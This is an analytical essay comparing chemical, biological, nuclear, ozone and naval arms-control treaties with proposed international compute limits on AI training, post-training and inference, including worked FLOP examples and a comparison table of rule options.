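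At a conference in Geneva in 1925, the United States proposed banning exports of gases intended for war, while admitting that someone would have to distinguish them from industrial gases. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would be defenceless against rivals that made their own gas. Nearly all the delegates thought an export ban had little value without a ban on use, so they wrote a separate protocol, barely a page long, that banned use.

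The Geneva Protocol did not provide for inspections. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate with gas and were not bound toward countries that had not joined, so they had reasons to keep stocks. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s although both countries were members, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. The Protocol gave the United Nations a legal basis for investigating such attacks, but only after they had happened. An investigation would come too late if an AI system had already caused an irreversible catastrophe.

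### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also covers the stages before use. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists bans on development, production, stockpiling and acquisition. Governments accepted these broad bans partly because their armies doubted that biological weapons would be useful in battle, and the United States had already given up its own in 1969.

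The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, according to the treaty text published by Kenya's Ministry of Interior (2024). The same culture can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme, whereas a complete ban on dangerous bacteria would have stopped vaccine research. Members had nine months to destroy banned stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

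The Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites President Boris Yeltsin's later admission that his country had violated the treaty. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI companies and governments could raise the same objection to data centre inspections.

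The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers every stage from development to use and has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Negotiators included production because the 1925 Geneva Protocol had left countries with large stocks. The OPCW's published definitions treat a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Zanders traces this purpose test to League of Nations committees that studied the questions the Protocol left open.

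Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on things they can measure. Members declare their weapons and relevant facilities, and inspectors check civilian plants that handle listed chemicals. Some rules depend on a plant's annual capacity. For example, a plant that could make less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals a year does not count as a weapons production facility. Nor does a plant where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work, makes up no more than 3% of output and is open to inspection. Measuring a data centre by the number and maximum speed of its chips would also be a test of capacity.

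Al Ramiah and colleagues report that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have verifiably destroyed nearly all declared chemical weapons. Undeclared weapons and unlisted chemicals were harder to control. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that is not on the treaty's inspection lists. The Novichok nerve agents used in England in 2018 were not listed either, until members added them in 2020. Using any of these chemicals as weapons was already illegal, but routine inspections covered much less activity than the ban did.

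### Civilian enrichment and existing stocks

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and produce other nuclear material for civilian use if they accept inspections. Few countries would have joined if they had to give up nuclear power. But the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, reactor fuel usually 3–5% and weapons material about 90%. Reaching 4% takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, by the standard formula for enrichment work and assuming the plant leaves 0.3% in its waste. A country with a large civilian plant has therefore already built most of what it needs to make bomb material.

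Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance. Countries declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it, check the layout of facilities and install surveillance equipment. This system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, so governments greatly strengthened the system. According to Baker, the strongest version has had no known major failures.

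That record doesn't show that inspections alone prevented the spread of nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that the main reason only nine countries have them is that most of the others decided the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. A country can also leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers may keep their weapons. A proposed fissile material cut-off treaty would stop them and others from producing more plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Its supporters chose to limit production because no country can build a bomb without one of these materials, and the plants that make them are large and few. Inspectors would monitor the plants and check that civilian material didn't go into weapons.

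In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, but left open whether it would cover existing stocks. Pakistan argues that ending only new production would make India's advantage permanent, while several nuclear powers want to exclude existing stocks. The conference needs unanimous agreement, and it has never produced the treaty.

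### Counting chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Millions of people owned these products, but only a small number of companies made the chemicals, and most of what they made eventually leaked into the air. Governments therefore limited production and trade instead of policing households. They also limited each country's consumption, which the treaty defines by a formula:

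consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 counts as having consumed 70 tonnes, even if no one has used them yet. Restrictions on trade with non-members gave other countries a reason to join.

Countries report their own figures each year, and scientists measure the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Computation leaves no such trace in the air, so an AI treaty would have no equivalent check on false declarations.

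The Montreal Protocol's limits on new production didn't remove the CFCs in old refrigerators and foams, which continued to leak. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and governments didn't agree to limit those until 2016. A two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every member, but adding new chemicals requires an amendment that each country must ratify. An AI treaty with similar rules could lower its pretraining threshold fairly quickly, but would take much longer to add inference.

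### Warships and underground tests

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how quickly competition can move to whatever a treaty doesn't limit. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000. Negotiators focused on battleships because they were the most powerful and expensive warships and were easy for rivals to see. The treaty also limited cruisers to 10,000 tons apiece and guns of 8 inches, but it didn't limit how many cruisers a country could build.

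The leading navies soon began building cruisers to the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed to stop them, and Britain, Japan and the United States did not agree to cap their total cruiser tonnage until 1930. The 1930 treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan fitted heavy weapons to torpedo boats below that size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in 1934. No inspectors checked the ships, and several exceeded their official tonnage.

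The 1922 treaty still ended the race to build battleships, and cruisers could not fully replace them. A pretraining-only limit would similarly do some good if post-training were a poor substitute for pretraining. But a navy couldn't turn a cruiser into a battleship by working on it longer, whereas a developer may be able to continue pretraining and call it post-training.

The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests also covered only some kinds of test. It banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on inspections for underground tests, so those remained legal. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries continued to develop weapons by testing underground.

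### Training as production, inference as use

In the simplest analogy with arms control, training an AI model corresponds to producing weapons, existing models to stockpiles, and inference to using weapons. The table matches possible AI limits with the treaties they most resemble.

| AI limit | Closest precedent | What would remain legal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Washington Naval Treaty | Unlimited post-training and inference |
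| All training above a threshold | Fissile material cut-off | Running existing models |
| Inference for banned purposes | Geneva Protocol | Training and possessing any model |
| Training, possession and use of banned models | Chemical Weapons Convention | Models and uses that the treaty permits |

MIRI's draft belongs mainly in the second row because it leaves existing models in use, though it also restricts research. The draft would probably cause a dispute like the one over fissile stocks. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If all large training runs stopped, American companies would keep that lead, and China could object as Pakistan has.

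The United States met a similar objection in 1946, when it proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance, according to a study cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). China would have less to fear from a training limit than the Soviet Union had from the Baruch Plan, because its companies already have strong models and can download others.

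### Copies, by-products and customers

Models are hard to compare with stocks of weapons because weights are easy to copy. Inspectors can watch a government destroy its declared stock of shells, but they can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model. Biological weapons are a closer match, since a laboratory can grow a large supply from a small sample. Zanders recounts that during the 1925 negotiations, the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski warned that countries could produce them cheaply and in complete secrecy. The Soviet biological weapons programme later showed that he was right about the secrecy.

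The case for limiting production is stronger for AI models than for chemical weapons because models are easy to copy. Governments could still destroy chemical weapons decades after producing them, but nobody can recall a model once it has been released.

The Montreal formula also fails for model weights, because a developer that exports them keeps a copy, whereas a country that exports a tonne of CFCs no longer has it. The formula would work better for computing time, because a chip running a foreign customer's job can't do other work at the same time. A national inference quota could count the computing done in a country, add what its residents buy abroad and subtract what its companies sell abroad, but providers would have to know where their customers are.

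Another difference is that using an AI model can help make a better one, through rollouts, synthetic data or automated research. Firing a shell doesn't help make another weapon, but running a nuclear reactor can, because it produces plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. IAEA inspectors therefore track fuel both before it enters a reactor and after it leaves.

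This supports treating inference as production when its output goes into another model. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a way to write such a rule, since it defines a precursor as any reactant that "takes part at any stage in the production" of a toxic chemical, by whatever method. A similar definition for AI would count rollouts and deliberately generated training data as part of a training run, even if separate machines produced them. Automated research is harder to cover because it may yield only an idea for a better algorithm. The Convention also bans developing chemical weapons, but routine inspections of chemical plants can't show what researchers are thinking about.

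Comparing inference to the use of weapons in war has a more obvious problem, because companies train models mainly so that customers can use them. The Geneva Protocol could ban gas attacks without depriving civilians of anything. An equivalent ban on all inference would be more like closing every nuclear power station to prevent the spread of bombs. Banning only harmful inference would require a rule based on the purpose of each use, which is much easier to write than to verify. The Montreal Protocol phased out products that people used every day, but manufacturers had developed substitutes. Nothing could replace inference in general, although approved models could replace a banned one for many customers.

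### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some researchers reject nuclear treaties as a guide to AI altogether. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons:

1. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons.
2. AI has no essential input that governments can control as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, other countries may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs.
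3. Even one old nuclear bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

They would rather rely on standards bodies, such as the one for civil aviation, and on agencies that already regulate particular uses. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also consider AI and nuclear technology too different. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that dozens of companies in many countries develop AI, and recommends focusing on norms for responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock down development.

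The second reason applies more to some limits than to others. Models are easy to copy and chips can be smuggled, which is a strong objection to controls on released models or small-scale inference, but a weaker one to a cap on the largest training runs, which still need thousands of chips. Norms for responsible behaviour would share a weakness of the Geneva Protocol, because a violation might become clear only after it had caused harm.

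Gradual improvement is a more serious problem for any training limit, since a model just below the threshold is almost as capable as one just above it. But nuclear technology has no obvious line between safe and dangerous uses either. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises involved disputes over where that line was, and that governments settled the question by negotiation. The IAEA, for instance, classes uranium as highly enriched from 20%, although nothing physical changes at that point. An AI threshold could also be a matter of convention and still be useful if the parties accepted it and inspectors could measure it.

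Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, argues that the comparison can be useful even if the two aren't closely similar, because it can show which policies would fail for AI and why. On that view, the fact that weights are easy to copy is a good reason not to expect an AI treaty to reduce the number of existing models as arms treaties reduced the number of warheads.

### Widening a treaty after it begins

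Treaties have often started with a narrow scope and expanded later. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. Inspections under the non-proliferation system began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. For AI, he recommends setting up a limited system early, with legal powers and methods that governments can extend when they have the political will.

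This favours an AI treaty that initially limits only training but requires countries to declare their chips and admit inspectors, because declarations and inspections would help if the parties later decided to limit inference. It also shows the danger of leaving out post-training at first. Cruisers and hydrofluorocarbons were also left out at first. The main naval powers competed in cruisers for eight years before capping them, and hydrofluorocarbons spread for much longer before they were limited.

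Governments were able to strengthen nuclear inspections after discovering Iraq's secret programme because Iraq had not yet built a bomb. They might not have as much time to correct a mistake under an AI treaty. If inspectors missed a training run and someone released the resulting model, stronger inspections could only prevent later runs.

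## Which rules lie between a pretraining-only limit and a limit on everything?

Several rules lie between capping only pretraining and capping every use of an AI chip. Negotiators could count the later stages of training toward the same limit as pretraining, give post-training its own limit, lower the training threshold to account for later gains, or restrict only some kinds of inference. A model that complies with one of these rules can violate another.

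### One model under four rules

Suppose the developer of the 30-billion-parameter example model adds reinforcement learning. Pretraining took 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The model then generates about 3.8 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains it on a tenth of them. Generating the rollouts takes 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on that tenth takes 6.9 × 10^22. Reinforcement learning uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP in total, 77% of it to generate rollouts.

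The table applies four rules to this model. The last is adapted from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which proposes counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of a model's original training compute.

| Rule | If rollouts count | If rollouts don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining-only limit of 10^24 FLOP | Legal, at 9 × 10^23 | Legal, at 9 × 10^23 |
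| Whole-training limit of 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, at 1.2 × 10^24 | Legal, at about 9.7 × 10^23 |
| Separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP | Illegal, at 3 × 10^23 | Legal, at about 6.9 × 10^22 |
| Whole-training limit of 10^24 FLOP that ignores post-training up to 15% | Illegal: post-training is 33%, so the total is 1.2 × 10^24 | Legal: post-training is 7.7%, so only the 9 × 10^23 counts |

Under three of the four rules, whether the developer complies depends on whether rollouts count. Leaving them out would also give developers a reason to discard more of them. Under the whole-training limit, this developer has 10^23 FLOP left for learning, enough for about 560 billion tokens. If it trained on only one rollout in fifty, generating the rollouts would take another 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so it could use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total and still comply with a limit of 10^24.

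The definition modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's treatment of precursors would close this gap if it also covered scoring and discarded rollouts. Inspectors would still have trouble telling rollouts from answers to customers. The treaty could count inference at a training site as training unless the developer proves with records that it served customers. Developers would then have to log their customer traffic or keep it on separate chips.

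*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system. This method suits a reporting duty better than a ban. If failed runs counted toward a ban's threshold, a developer whose first attempt crashed might be unable to try again. Reports that list each stage separately would show the parties how quickly compute for rollouts and synthetic data was growing, and the parties could then widen the ban.

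### What a separate post-training limit is for

Among the proposals whose thresholds Koopmanschap and Barten list, only MIRI's has a numerical limit on post-training, set at 10^23 FLOP. For new models, a limit on total training compute would have mostly the same effect. The two differ for a developer that uses 10^23 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, which is well below a total limit of 10^24 but above the post-training limit. Prohibiting that model might make sense if long reinforcement learning runs were unusually dangerous, but the largest gains per FLOP seem to come early in the runs, and the post-training limit would still allow those.

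Existing models do need a separate rule. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a total limit of 10^24 would prohibit even the smallest adjustment to it. The parties could give such models an allowance for further training, but the size of the allowance depends greatly on how they define it:

| Allowance | Further training permitted for gpt-oss-120b |
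|---|---|
| Fixed amount, as in MIRI's draft | 10^23 FLOP |
| 15% of original training, from Pistillo and Villalobos | 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| One third of original training, from the European Commission's test for modified models | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

Like the Commission's test, the 15% rule suits reporting and safety duties better than a ban.

The 15% figure is also based on pretraining data. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest increase in compute that would clearly improve a model, and counted a 2% fall in prediction error as a clear improvement. Under the scaling relationship they used, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so compute must be multiplied by 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, an increase of 14.4%. Reinforcement learning can improve a model with much less. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used under 4% of its pretraining compute, so this rule would not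 have covered it.

Pistillo and Villalobos expected the rule to affect only large organisations. They put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $100 million, so 15% of that compute would cost about $15 million. At the same price per FLOP, 15% of a 10^24 FLOP run would cost only $150,000, which many small companies and university groups could afford. A treaty with a low threshold would therefore need a different way to avoid affecting them.

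### Keeping a running total

Any limit on several stages needs a total that stays with the model. Each time someone trains it further, they would update the total like this:

new total = all earlier computation behind the model, each part counted once + computation in the new round

Suppose the developer gives the example model four rounds of reinforcement learning at 3 × 10^22 FLOP each. If the limits apply to a running total, the fourth round breaks both, because it brings post-training to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the model's total to 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP.

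A company that acquires a model should also inherit its compute total. Otherwise, some fine-tuning could go uncounted. California's vetoed SB 1047 treated fine-tuning above 3 × 10^25 operations as creating a new covered model, but apparently only if the original model had already passed 10^26. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 operations would not have counted. For existing open-weight models with no published figure, inspectors could issue an official estimate for everyone to use.

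Recording every small change to a model would be impractical. By the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models. A treaty could, for example, exempt a developer whose runs on one model total less than 10^21 FLOP. The exemption would have to apply to the total, because a developer could otherwise split a large run into exempt pieces.

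### Inherited and distilled models

Adding up the totals of related models can count the same training several times. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It makes a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist from copies of the base, using another 5 × 10^22 FLOP for each. It then trains the base model on text from both specialists, which takes 10^23 FLOP including the text generation. Adding all three models' totals to the compute for the final round gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because the base model's pretraining is counted three times. Counting each computation once gives 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal.

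The compute causal graph in Keep the Future Human avoids double counting because it is a set of computations, so each one appears only once. The same pretraining can still appear in the totals of two models, but this isn't double counting because the limit applies to each model separately.

It is harder to decide whether the total for a model distilled from an existing frontier model should include the compute used to train that teacher. If it does, every student of gpt-oss-120b starts at 5 × 10^24 FLOP and is illegal under a 10^24 limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* favours counting the teacher's compute, and criticises the industry's Frontier Model Forum for rules that leave it out. In a treaty like MIRI's, counting it would effectively ban distillation from existing frontier models.

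Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a limit about ten times lower for distilled models as one alternative. Inspectors would need to know only whether the developer used a teacher model, not how much compute went into the teacher. The factor of ten is a rough guess. The studies they cite report compute savings from 60% to 98%, and some compare only model sizes. The rule would also need a minimum share of teacher-written data, or a few AI-written web pages in the training data could cut a developer's limit by a factor of ten.

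The parties should choose only one of these approaches, because counting the teacher's training and also lowering the limit would penalise the student twice for the same advantage. Under either approach, they should count the compute used to generate the teacher's text, since that compute is part of the new project.

A running total of compute can still miss gains from reusing a trained model. In model expansion, developers add untrained parameters to a small trained model and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite figures showing that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. At 76%, 10^24 FLOP would train a model that would otherwise take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

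### Lowering the threshold to leave a margin

Negotiators could set the training limit low enough to allow for the capability that inference adds, without counting inference itself. At Ruiloba Portilla's ratio, 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference is equivalent to one order of magnitude more training, so running a model with 100 times more inference is like training it with about 27 times more compute (10^(2 ÷ 1.4)). The corrected ratio of 1.16 raises the figure to about 53. Each figure is an upper bound for its ratio because returns to inference level off, but the ratio may differ on other tasks.

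If a model became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP in ordinary use, a margin of 27 would put the training limit at 3.7 × 10^24, and a margin of 53 would put it at 1.9 × 10^24. Better algorithms require a further reduction. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after its proposal. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a two-year delay would reduce the limit from 3.7 × 10^24 to about 4 × 10^23, which would make the example model's pretraining alone illegal.

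Negotiators shouldn't also divide by ten for the gains of early reasoning models, because those gains already include the effect of longer reasoning. They could start with a smaller margin if the treaty made it easy to lower the limits later. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower them as algorithms improve.

Some kinds of model may need a larger margin than others. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how President Biden's rescinded order set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. ESM3, the biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the lower threshold.

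With a margin, inspectors don't have to look at anyone's inference, but people can't train useful models that they would have run only in ordinary ways. A margin also makes illegal training runs harder to find, because they need fewer chips. It does nothing about existing models, and with 100 times more inference, gpt-oss-120b could perform like a model trained with up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the danger level assumed here.

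### Counting inference or capping its speed

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting inference above a baseline into training compute and adding it to the model's total. They give a baseline of about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24. In their example, a developer raises this to 10^15, which they treat as equivalent to 100 times more training, so the model counts as 10^26. (They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

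The baseline is far too low to use in a treaty, because 10^11 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to generate one token. The example model uses 6 × 10^13 FLOP to write an ordinary 1,000-token answer, which is 600 times the baseline. Even if the baseline were 1,000 tokens, the model is so close to the 10^24 limit that, at Ruiloba Portilla's ratio, answers about 16% longer would put it over. A customer could therefore make a legal model illegal by asking a harder question that needs a longer answer. The conversion is more useful for choosing a margin before training begins.

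A rate cap avoids the conversion, but the published caps wouldn't stop someone from using a lot of inference on a few problems. At 10^19 FLOP/s, the maximum in *A Narrow Path*, a system could do the operations the example model needs for a billion-token answer in six seconds. These caps would mainly restrict huge numbers of agents working together.

A cap on each facility can't replace a training limit either. To stop a site from reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year, the cap would have to be about 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s (32 H100s at full speed), and the example chatbot needs 22 times that much.

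Legal liability can also depend on inference speed. Keep the Future Human proposes making developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers could claim an exemption by credibly estimating that their training compute and maximum inference rate were each at most a tenth of the relevant cap. This would discourage developers from approaching the caps but wouldn't ban anything more.

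### Approved models and banned purposes

Under an approved-model list, declared data centres could run only the models on the list. Evaluators would test each model with large inference budgets and good scaffolds before adding its exact weights. Further training would change the weights, so the new version would need approval however little compute the developer had used. This is the only rule here that could catch a small but effective round of post-training.

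Keep the Future Human proposes grading approval requirements by whether a model is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model strong in two would need independent safety audits and an approved argument that its risks were low enough. A model strong in all three would also need an approved safety plan before training. These categories could cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but governments would argue about what counts as strong.

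Testing every modified model would overwhelm evaluators, so they might have to approve minor changes automatically. That would reopen part of the gap. Rival governments could also delay each other's products, unless the treaty set deadlines for decisions and allowed appeals.

A ban by purpose would restrict the work a model does rather than the model itself. The research rules in MIRI's draft offer a possible structure. A technical body would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, and researchers could do controlled research under monitoring. Specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling would remain unrestricted. A treaty could apply the same categories to AI agents, letting them do controlled research only at monitored sites.

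Inspectors would need extensive access to enforce this. AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies instead of waiting for new verification technology. They could read project plans and question staff, which would help them judge what a computation was for. Governments would probably resist giving the same access to military laboratories, and smaller companies could do banned work without auditors present.

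### Controls that begin when a model becomes dangerous

Barnett and Scher and colleagues would leave inference alone until a model became dangerous to run. MIRI's draft has no procedure for introducing inference controls, but its emergency procedure could be adapted. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of undeclared clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after 30 days unless approved by the Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China, each with a veto. If inference controls worked this way, either country could end them after 30 days by vetoing their extension, even if it had trained the dangerous model itself. Controls that continued until both countries agreed to lift them would be safer, but harder to negotiate.

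The treaty would have to specify in advance the tests and the level that triggers controls, since a country with a valuable model would have reason to dispute the result later. Evaluators would also need to test models before release, because nobody can recall published weights. MIRI's draft would let inspectors obtain saved versions of a model during any training run above 10^22 FLOP and pause the run if the model's capabilities looked worrying. Both training stages of the example model exceed that threshold.

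*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that evaluations may miss some capabilities, and that others may appear only after fine-tuning or better prompting. Evaluators would therefore have to retest models already in use, especially after major improvements in scaffolds.

Inspectors would also have to prepare before the trigger. Secure monitoring equipment could take years to develop, and without it they could respond immediately only by switching chips off. A treaty could require operators to install logging equipment from the start but keep the logs sealed. If a model failed the tests, inspectors could open the logs, allow only approved models to run, and switch off the chips whose use they still couldn't verify.

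### The rules compared

The costs below assume thresholds like those in the published drafts.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost | What inspectors must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining-only limit | Large pretraining runs | Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference | Fewer new base models | Chip records, and enough code and data to recognise disguised pretraining |
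| Whole-training limit that counts rollouts | All training compute behind a new model | Better algorithms, scaffolds and longer inference | Less training and more record-keeping for developers | Records of every round, rollouts and inherited totals |
| Separate post-training limit | Large changes to existing models | Early gains that need little compute | Less freedom to adapt open models | Records of fairly small training runs |
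| Lower training limit with a margin | Some of the later gains of new models | Existing models and gains beyond the margin | Useful models that nobody may train | Smaller training sites |
| Inference converted into training compute | Models run far above a baseline | Use on undeclared computers | Legal models that become illegal in use | Compute used for each request |
| Rate cap per system | Huge groups of agents working together | Heavy inference on a few problems | Little for most services | Which chips and conversations are connected |
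| Rate cap per facility | Very large concentrations of computing | Work spread over many sites | Idle or relocated chips | Chip counts and power supply |
| Approved models only | Untested or modified models in declared data centres | Harmful use of approved models, and undeclared computers | Testing and delays for each version | Model weights and samples of users' conversations |
| Ban by purpose | Recognisable AI research by agents | Research disguised as ordinary programming | Mistaken restrictions on software work | Private requests, project plans and staff |
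| Controls triggered by a dangerous model | Inference on models that fail the tests | Dangers the tests miss, and copies already released | Little at first, then sudden disruption | Test results at first, then records of use |
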